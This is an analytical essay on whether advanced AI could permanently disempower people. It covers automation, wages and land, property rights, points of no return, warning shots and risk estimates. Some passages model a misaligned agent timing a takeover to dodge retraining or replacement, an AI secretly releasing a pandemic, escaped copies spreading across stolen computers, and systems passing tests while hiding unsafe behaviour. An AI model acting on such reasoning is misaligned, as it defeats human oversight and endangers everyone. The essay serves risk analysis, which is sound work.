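Tacit skill is a more basic problem for Binder's calculation because it assumes full automation from the start. The tables record how much the chip industry spends on equipment, but not whether anybody outside one Dutch company knows how to make it. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, although American chipmakers import that equipment. A forum post introducing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the broader point that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very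 little about how likely it is.

Binder argues that if machines couldn't do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That works as an argument about growth, but step 4 is about independence from human workers. An economy that was 95 per cent automated might be 20 times its present size and still halt if the people who did the last 5 per cent stopped working.

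Binder also doubts that regulation could prevent the build-out, because any country that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. This argument is strong for robots, which many countries could make, but weaker for advanced chips, because a few governments could restrict the supply of the machines that make them. Those governments would have to agree to forgo a great deal of money, and keep to the agreement while other countries tried to build their own machines.

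### Bargaining while the chain is incomplete

People's bargaining power would probably rise before it fell. Binder expects that factories might employ more people during the boom, because robots would be scarce and every idle plant would be worth running. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those workers could delay the process, though many other people could learn most of their jobs.

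The specialists in the last few links would be much harder to replace, but their power would vary. If repair crews let the grid fail, hospitals and water pumps would fail too, so people might give in before the agent did. Chip engineers could hold out for longer without hurting anyone. But if the agent's existing chips would last five years and it could learn to make its own in four, it could outlast a strike by the engineers.

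Returning to human labour could also become physically difficult. In the third part of his series, Binder expects faster growth once producers remove the equipment and services that only human workers need. A factory without lights, stairs or handrails would be cheaper to build, but people couldn't easily take it over.

If production capacity doubles every year or two, the world could go from the first useful robots to a closed chain in less than a decade. That is short compared with the time governments usually take to reach agreement, and by the end people would have little labour left to withhold. Binder worries that governments would also stop needing citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and would have less reason to listen to them.

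An agent whose aims conflict with people's would often have reason to wait for this. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of success if it acts now, because it still depends on people, and a 90 per cent chance in five years, when the chain is closed. Suppose also that in each year there is a 10 per cent risk that developers discover its aims, retrain it or replace it. Its chance of success if it waits is

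0.9⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 30 per cent, waiting gives it a chance of only 0.7⁵ × 0.9, or about 15 per cent, and it does better by acting at once. The two options are equal at a risk of about 26 per cent.

Developers now replace their leading models within months, so an agent that cared only about what it could achieve itself would run a high risk of being replaced first. It might act early, while it still needed people and they had a good chance of stopping it. An agent that expected later models to share its aims could wait. It wouldn't have to secretly develop the machines it needed to replace human workers, because companies already have commercial reasons to build most of them.

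## Whether people would keep the resources they need

In step 5 of the argument, benwr predicts that people will probably lack what they need to survive once machines can do the physical work. For that to happen, people would have to lose all three of their present sources of income: their work, their property, and the goodwill of others, including governments. People who were useless to every AI agent could still have enough to live on, just as most retired people now live on savings, pensions and help from their families.

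Survival depends mainly on land and energy. A person needs only about 100 watts of food energy, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. But farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, or 0.6 hectares per person.

### Why people might still find work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but argues that people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if the work they give up to do it is worth less than the work anyone else would give up.

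Smith's example involves two jobs. The table adds one invented figure, the $20, because Smith says only that the human doctor's other work would be worth much less.

| | Value as a doctor | Value as an electrical engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using 1 gigaflop of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human, working for an hour | $200 | $20 |

Together they produce $1,020 if the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, and $2,200 if they swap jobs. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but each appointment it takes costs $2,000 in lost engineering, so it makes sense to hire the human and pay her up to $200.

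This works because computing power is limited and the human doctor doesn't use any. Smith argues that making more computing power doesn't change the result, because a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do. If the economy grew enough, people might even pay $2,000 for an appointment with a human doctor.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the model's simplifying assumptions fail in a world of very capable AI. The example assumes, for instance, that hiring a person takes no computing power. If an AI needed a tenth of a gigaflop to brief the doctor and check her work, it would give up $200 of engineering, and there would be no gain from hiring her.

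### When machines can outbid people for land and energy

The example also leaves out the resources the doctor needs to live. Suppose that her food, housing and heating use one unit of land and energy for each hour she works, and that the same unit could run another gigaflop of computing. If the chips and other equipment for that gigaflop cost $1,950, the machine's owner can pay at most $50 for the unit, and the doctor can outbid him with her $200. If the equipment costs only $500, he can pay up to $1,500 and outbid her. She then can't afford the food, housing and heating she needs, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

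Smith accepts that this could happen and compares it to what happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made better use of the land and human effort that horses needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Smith expects computing to stay scarce for reasons other than energy. As evidence, he cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, although energy prices have changed little. But if machines learn to build chip factories, as the closed chain in the previous section requires, equipment could become much cheaper, and land and energy would then be the main limits. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and he suggested legal limits on data centres.

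People can starve because they can't afford food, even when there is no great shortage of it. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. About three million people died in the famine, many of them labourers whose wages had risen far less than the price of rice. Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage, but few deny that the price of rice contributed to the deaths.

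Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general argument with a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, including AI systems that can do any job. K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow n-fold on the same amount of land, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ, where c is the exponent on land. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, wages fall by about half, and A would only have to double to make up for it.

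Wages fall much further relative to land rents. In the same expansion, the rent on a hectare rises about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Barnett doesn't make this comparison, but it follows from his formula. General improvements in technology don't help, because they raise wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need to own land or find ways to grow food on much less of it.

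In an economy without AI, starvation eventually stops wages from falling, because fewer workers are left and employers have to pay more. Barnett points out that this limit disappears if AI systems can do the same work. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI system, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years before they fall, as AI speeds up invention. But invention can't continue at the same rate forever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. Neither estimate comes from the formula, which contains no dates.

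### Wages that stop growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages, even though he assumes AI can eventually do all valuable work. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary. AI systems end up doing at least part of every bottleneck job, but people may keep some supplementary jobs because automating them would waste computing power.

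No one will then pay a worker more than the computing power needed to replace them costs. If the computing power needed to replace a nurse for an hour could produce $40 of something else, a hospital won't pay her more than $40 for that hour. Her wage stays above zero, but it stops rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

The world's computers could take a while to match the computing power of all human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match everyone's. The estimates for the brain are very uncertain.

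A tiny share of income needn't mean poverty. If labour's share falls from 60 per cent to 0.06 per cent while the economy grows 2,000-fold, total wages double. Workers would be poor only compared with the owners of computers. They might also feel unneeded, the feeling Restrepo's title refers to. If half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, hardly anyone would notice.

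Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall. Suppose some workers left to live in a zone without AI and produced exactly what they had produced before. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy outside wouldn't be using them efficiently, which would contradict the assumption of competitive markets. So wages outside must be at least as high as they were before AI.

The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with machines for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, and adds in a footnote that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring for people as a group if they own the land, but tenants wouldn't receive the extra rent. In a published *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025)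 add that materials such as rare earth minerals might also limit growth. They call the benefits to workers "much less assured" because wages have fallen in the past when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and because the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work adds to output.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise smoothly, although workers in particular jobs have bad years. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when somebody works out how to automate the last task that only people like her could do. The economist Anton Korinek expects something similar for wages as a whole, according to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks. He thinks wages will probably rise until automation passes a threshold,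 and then collapse.

### Whether people would still want people

Customers may keep paying for human work even when machines do it better. Barnett expects people to distrust AI in government and management for a while, which would protect some jobs. That protection is unlikely to last if AI performs well.

People's preference for human company could last longer. Restrepo doubts that it would matter much in medicine, because few parents would refuse a sick child the best treatment just because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that nobody can automate an athlete, because the audience comes to watch a person struggle. The interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, also names the "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce.

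Even a weak preference for being served by humans could lead to a lot of spending on human service. If the economy grew 1,000-fold and customers spent 1 per cent of their income this way, they would spend ten times what the whole world produces today. But that would not guarantee enough jobs for everyone. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for fun, though far fewer than they once kept for work.

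The customers also have to be people with money, because an AI agent presumably has no use for a live concert. If people owned nothing, they could still cut each other's hair and sing to each other, but this wouldn't get them food from an economy that machines owned. So the preference for human service spreads wealth among people, but it keeps them alive only if some of them own enough to buy what the rest need.

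### Whether AI systems would respect property

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation will probably make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. The three published it on the blog of Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

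If shares grew 100-fold, someone with $10,000 in them would have $1 million, but someone with no shares would gain nothing. The poorest half of the world's people, who own only about 2 per cent of its wealth, would need public support. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the proceeds.

All this assumes that AI systems leave people's property alone. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). AI systems with different aims would need property and contracts to deal with one another. If they took everything from people, any of them might be next, so they might prefer to keep a system of law that protects everyone.

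In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that people give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI system that can't own anything, and that people can switch off whenever they like, has little to lose by attacking them, but one that can trade with people has a future income to protect.

Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to an AI system, and it values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Trading forever is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If an attack would end all trade and had a 60 per cent chance of seizing property worth 150, it would be worth 90, so the system does better by trading. But if people's goods and services are worth only 1 a year to the system, trade is worth 10 and the system does better by attacking. The incentive to leave people's property alone is therefore weakest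 when they have little to sell, which is when they need that incentive most.

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that draws on Salib and Goldstein's paper, describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it can legally earn money and buy paperclips, it has little reason to risk theft or fraud. The post assumes, however, that this AI is about as capable as a person, and an agent that could outwit the police would have much less to fear from breaking the law.

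One commenter on the post replied that an AI will look for ways to evade or change any rule that keeps it from something it wants. In the commenter's example, an AI would gain from secretly releasing a pandemic. If success doubled its wealth and it had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything, its expected wealth would still be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it had. The post's author answered that the law can give most agents, though not all, good reasons to cooperate.

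Changing the rules is the bigger danger for people who have become powerless, because a law can protect some owners without protecting others. Between 1604 and 1914, the British Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts that enclosed common land, covering about a fifth of England. Villagers with formal rights usually got a plot in return, but many who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood by custom got nothing. The landowners had no reason to worry about the precedent, since they controlled Parliament and the acts didn't threaten their estates.

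Hanson's argument therefore depends on how easily AI systems could deny people property rights while keeping their own. If human and AI property were thoroughly mixed, with pension funds owning shares in companies that thousands of AI systems traded with, cancelling the human shares might disrupt contracts that the AI systems relied on. But a rule that only AI systems may own land would be simple to write, and no AI system would lose by it. A single agent far ahead of all the others would also have no equals to reassure that their property was safe.

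### Losing resources without a seizure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might also lose their resources even if no agent broke a rule or wanted to harm them. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so a government that let its population starve would ruin itself.

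As AI replaces people, the second reason disappears, which also removes much of the first. People without wages buy less, so companies have less reason to make what they want. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, which use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Each change makes the next harder to resist, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. Eventually, people may be unable to obtain basic necessities, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

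The economist Tyler Cowen replied on his blog that he expected AI to be spread among many human owners, with plenty of checks and balances. He saw no good argument that AI systems would collude against people. He added that any single person is already helpless against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on anyone except criminals.

Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that AI systems would collude, so that part of Cowen's reply doesn't apply to their argument. His point about ownership is harder to answer. If a company replaces its workers with AI, the profits go to its shareholders, and most shareholders are ultimately people. The argument that people would be dispossessed therefore depends on showing that these owners would lose control of their companies, or that they would keep their wealth but no longer be able to buy what they need with it.

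The second is possible but slow. Suppose the economy and a family's investments both grow 10 per cent a year, but the family spends 4 per cent of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows only 6 per cent. After 50 years the family is 18 times as rich. But if land prices have kept up with the economy, they have risen 117-fold, and the family can afford less than a sixth as much land as before. After 200 years it can afford less than a thousandth. The family is poorer only relative to others until it can no longer afford enough land to feed itself, and it could prevent that by buying a farm long before then and keeping it.

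Retired people are another problem for the argument. Employers don't need them, but in many democracies they get generous pensions, partly because they vote. That suggests people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful. The evidence is imperfect, because workers have their own reasons to support pensions. Most of them have parents and expect to grow old.

### What oil states show

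Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about governments and companies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals that a government funded by oil lacks. Economists call the result the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on every country, because powerful people will get their income from machines and no longer gain by investing in anyone else.

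The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and began to collect most of the money.

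If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the income from AI. At present, that income goes mainly to companies in a few countries. A country without such companies could lose its people's wages and gain nothing to tax, which would leave it worse off than an oil state.

Oil states also vary widely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved roughly $2 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and charges them no income tax, but in 2024 its ruler suspended parliament for up to four years, and the government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people. Equatorial Guinea became one of the richest countries in Africa per head while most of its people stayed poor.

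Kuwaitis lost political power but kept a comfortable income, at least if they kept their citizenship. So the analogy with oil states is much stronger evidence that people would lose their say than that they would starve. It may understate the danger, though, because even oil states need human doctors, drivers and soldiers, and fully automated states would not. Norway's example suggests that people should set up the institutions for sharing the income before it arrives.

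The likelihood of the bad outcome remains a matter of judgement. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but very serious. Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's use of energy if human lives were at stake. Both judgements are about governments that people still control.

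### Whether an AI would spare people because it costs little

If people could no longer secure resources through work or property, they would depend on AI systems choosing to leave them some. Some optimists think this is likely because people need so little. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI civilisation that captured all the rest would give up very little by leaving Earth its share.

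Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth its sunlight because it is such a small share of the Sun's output. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he notes that the same share of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18. He argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77.18 just because he can afford it, or even in exchange for something, unless he wants it and can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. The essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, limits the conclusion to superintelligences that don't care about people.

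Yudkowsky is right that the small size of a sacrifice isn't a reason to make it. But his comparison between an AI that won't spare Earth and Bernard Arnault refusing to give someone $77 exaggerates how stingy the AI would have to be. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would take more than $600 billion, which Arnault doesn't have, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people might pose a danger as well as use up resources. They have built one superintelligence and could build a rival to it, and killing them might be easier than guarding against that rival. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk from people to almost nothing with far less than a trillionth of its resources. Because people would need so few resources and pose so little danger, he argues,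 even a very slight preference about whether they live or die would decide whether they survive.

Christiano thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would care slightly about people, as people do about animals. Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, in exactly the right way, those people might well have enjoyable lives. He doubts that training would produce that kind of caring, because an AI that was vaguely kind to weaker creatures might prefer to help some other creature, or might redesign people into something easier to please.

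A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times the energy that people use now. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would take about 450 times as much, but 380 terawatts could light enough greenhouses to feed everyone.

To spare people, an AI would have to give up much more at the start, before it could use the rest of the solar system. Farms and pastures take up nearly a tenth of Earth's surface. The AI would also have to limit the heat its industry released. If machines on Earth released a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the average temperature would rise by roughly 6°C, even without the feedbacks that make warming worse. That would take about 600 times present energy use, or a little over nine doublings. At the fastest rates in the previous section, an economy could get there in 10 to 20 years. An AI that cared about people would have to stop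 expanding on Earth by then and move its industry into space, which might delay its growth by years. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources for people might not accept that delay.

Christiano estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that misaligned AI systems would kill people if they took over. His estimate includes deaths from the fighting, from indifference, and from AI systems that actively want people dead. If he is right, benwr's "likely" in step 5 is slightly too strong as a prediction of death. The survivors would keep their food and homes only because the AI preferred it, and if that preference changed, they could not hold the AI to the arrangement.

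## Whether there is a day after which control cannot be regained

An AI that could cut off people's food at will would already have taken control from them at some earlier date. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr puts that date on the day somebody creates a strategically superhuman agent that meets neither safety condition. If that is right, nothing people did after that day would be likely to win control back.

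### Too late before anything looks wrong

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, calls such a date the point of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover*, he defines it as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it by much. That day could come years before AI systems are visibly in charge of anything.

He gives three examples of how people could pass a point of no return. A company might safely contain a superhuman agent but have too little time to convince rivals of the danger before they release their own. Weaker systems might spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might make public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. Only the agent in the first example resembles the one benwr fears, and it is still contained.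 People could therefore pass a point of no return before the day benwr describes.

Whether it is too late also depends on who is trying to act. A few researchers might run out of useful things to do while a government could still cut the power to a data centre. Kokotajlo's definition is about people like those researchers, so it could be too late for them even if humanity as a whole had not lost.

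Some writers also describe a "soft" point of no return, after which people could still switch AI systems off but governments no longer have the will to do it. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* objects that political will comes and goes, so governments that lack it today may regain it. That seems right unless something prevents this, for example if hospitals and food supplies would fail without the systems.

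### Creation, deployment and resources

benwr's claim is about the day of creation, but an unsafe agent would have to get through several stages before people lost the ability to stop it.

| Stage | What has changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A trained model exists on its developer's computers | Delete it or never run it |
| Deployment | The agent can affect the outside world | Switch it off, if they notice and know where it runs |
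| Acquiring resources | It has money, computers or allies that its developer doesn't control | Freeze accounts, seize computers, win over the allies |
| Irreversibility | It can defeat or outlast every such attempt | Nothing that would work |

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, whether or not it has been launched as a product. A system that only gives instructions counts if people follow them. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

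The claim that people have already lost when the agent is created is weak if taken literally, because a model that nobody runs can't do anything. But benwr counts resources and access as part of strategic ability. A newly trained model therefore isn't yet strategically superhuman, and benwr's "day" falls in the third row of the table. The claim is much easier to defend there, especially once the agent has resources that people can't find or take back. It is also less useful as a warning, because developers couldn't tell on the day they finished training a model whether they had created such an agent.

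People may still be able to regain control from an agent that has its own resources. Suppose it runs one copy of itself on each of 1,000 stolen computers, and investigators shut down 30 per cent of the copies every week. If the surviving copies then increase their number by 20 per cent, the total falls to 840 after a week and to nothing within a year. If they increase it by 50 per cent, the total is 1,050 after a week and more than 12,000 after a year. The two cases would look much alike at first. Even in the second case, the total would start to fall if the investigators could shut down 35 per cent of the copies each week. People have lost control for good only if they can't improve their efforts enough to make the number of copies fall.

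### Lost positions in chess

The best comparison for benwr's claim is a lost position in chess, where the opponent can force a win whatever the player does. Programmers have used computers to solve every ending with seven pieces or fewer. In some of these endings, one side has already lost but can put off checkmate for more than 500 moves (ignoring the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move). Most people looking at the board would not be able to tell that this side had lost.

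"Lost" here assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, and real players often escape because the opponent makes a mistake. A much stronger player can even win from a losing position. A version of the chess program Leela, trained to play with a piece missing, has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, which should be a losing handicap. On their blog Windows on Theory, Barak and Edelman say that even the best human players can no longer compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop. So whether people had lost to an agent would depend on the difference in skill as well as on what each side held.

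The comparison with chess is inaccurate in several ways. Chess players know every legal move and see the whole board, but nobody has a list of everything that people or an AI agent might do. An agent could invent a new weapon, and people could invent a defence against it. Chess has only two players, but a rival company, a foreign government or another AI system might stop the agent for its own reasons. People could also get advice from any AI system they trusted, while chess forbids outside help. The rules of chess also don't let a player win by switching off the opponent, which is roughly how OpenAI dealt with its agents.

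People could therefore almost never be sure that they had lost control for good. A government that believed the day had passed might stop trying when it could still regain control, just as a chess player might resign a position that was really a draw.

### Losing control a little at a time

There may be no particular day after which control cannot be regained. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and may already have begun to. There may also be no such day if people hand over their work and institutions piece by piece, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

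Suppose people would have a 95 per cent chance of regaining control if they made an all-out effort today, and each year of delay reduces that chance by a tenth of its value. After seven years the chance is about 45 per cent, and after 22 years it is about 9 per cent. Because the chance falls gradually, anyone who wants to name a date after which control cannot be regained has to choose a cut-off.

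The objection refutes the idea of a single day after which control cannot be regained, but the loss can still be lasting. After 30 years the chance is down to 4 per cent, and by then people have more or less lost. The objection also makes benwr's advice less helpful, because someone watching for one agent to cross a threshold could miss a gradual loss.

### Early failures as warnings

Weak AI systems are easier to stop than strong ones, and they are worse at judging what they can get away with. People should therefore see unsafe behavior while they can still correct it. Carlsmith calls such cases "warning shots". He cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

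Frightening failures can also make drastic measures possible. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have avoided human cloning even though they could probably have done it. The incidents of 2026 likewise led to pauses in training and a lawsuit.

Carlsmith still thinks relying on warnings is too optimistic, partly because people may fix the behavior without fixing its cause. Punishing a system for lying may only teach it "don't tell lies that would get detected". Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, ran into a similar problem when he tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. He tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. Without any intelligence, the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and start again afterwards. When he varied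 the test to make it harder to detect, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 would seize power if they could. The tests expose 80 of the 100, and the developers discard them. Of the 920 models left, 20 are dangerous. The dangerous share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the remaining 20 passed every test, so the developers may conclude that they have solved the problem.

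Companies and governments may also go ahead despite a warning. Carlsmith gives the example of climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

Warnings are therefore a good reason to doubt benwr's claim only if people can fix the underlying problem between the first clear warning and the first strategically superhuman agent. Nobody knows how long that gap will be or how long a fix will take. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. If he is right, there may be time for little more than emergency repairs.

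### AI systems that check one another

An unsafe agent would probably not be the only capable AI system in the world. Carlsmith points out that whether it gains power depends on its opponents as well as on its own ability, and that they will have AI too. If people had trustworthy systems about as capable as the unsafe one, those systems could look for it, defend computers against it and copy its better methods, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests. The unsafe agent would then be a limited threat, comparable to another criminal gang.

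How much protection we get from having AI systems check one another depends on whether their failures are related, as with several barriers around one agent. Suppose each of five equally capable systems has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. If the failures are independent, all five will be unsafe only about once in 3,000 cases. But if their developers all used the same training method, and the 20 per cent is the chance that the method has a hidden flaw, all five will be unsafe one time in five, leaving no safe system to check the others.

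Unsafe systems might also balance one another without doing people any good. Carlsmith compares people in such a world to chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or government rules it. For the balance to protect people, some of the powerful systems have to act on people's behalf and keep up with those that don't. That gets harder if making a system safe also makes it slower or more expensive.

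Creating one unsafe agent isn't a loss of control if there are plenty of safe systems to match it, though it could be if the agent came first or was far ahead of the rest. This objection is a more serious problem for benwr's claim than the other two, because it applies even if the agent appears without warning.

### Multiplying Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to quantify an argument like benwr's. His argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

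| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
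| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his result of about 5 per cent "highly-unstable". Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would change it to 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would change it to 1.8 per cent. With his most pessimistic figures, Carlsmith got about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

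Carlsmith's fifth premise bears most directly on benwr's "day". Even after AI systems have sought power and done $1 trillion of damage, he puts the chance that this leads to permanent disempowerment at 40 per cent, which leaves a 60 per cent chance that people recover. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose control as soon as such systems are created. But Carlsmith's systems only have to beat the best individuals at certain tasks, while benwr's have to beat the best groups.

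Some critics distrust the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, because almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him about a 50 per cent chance at each.

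People who multiply probabilities in this way often forget that the outcome of one stage is evidence about the next. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe, and each of two safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of failing if it is easy and a 90 per cent chance if it is hard. Each safeguard then has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, so simple multiplication gives a 25 per cent chance that both fail. The correct figure is 41 per cent, the average of 1 per cent in the easy case and 81 per cent in the hard case, because the first safeguard's failure suggests that the problem is hard and the second is therefore more likely to fail.

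Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to take account of this, and he also wrote a version with only three premises. Dividing the argument into steps also guards against the opposite mistake of believing a long story because each part sounds plausible, and it lets critics say exactly where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are still in training.

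### What surveys of researchers found

The newest large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 of them (about 10 per cent) replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in 2023, and their mean answer was 18.3 per cent.

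In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, while another quarter answered at least 25 per cent. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

A low response rate could bias the results if worried researchers are more likely to reply. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about a third of those invited. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but response rates are much easier to compare by characteristics such as country or seniority than by opinion. Portfolio adds that the survey probably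 underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard debate gave a median of about 50 per cent to a similar question, but its members had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, was before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

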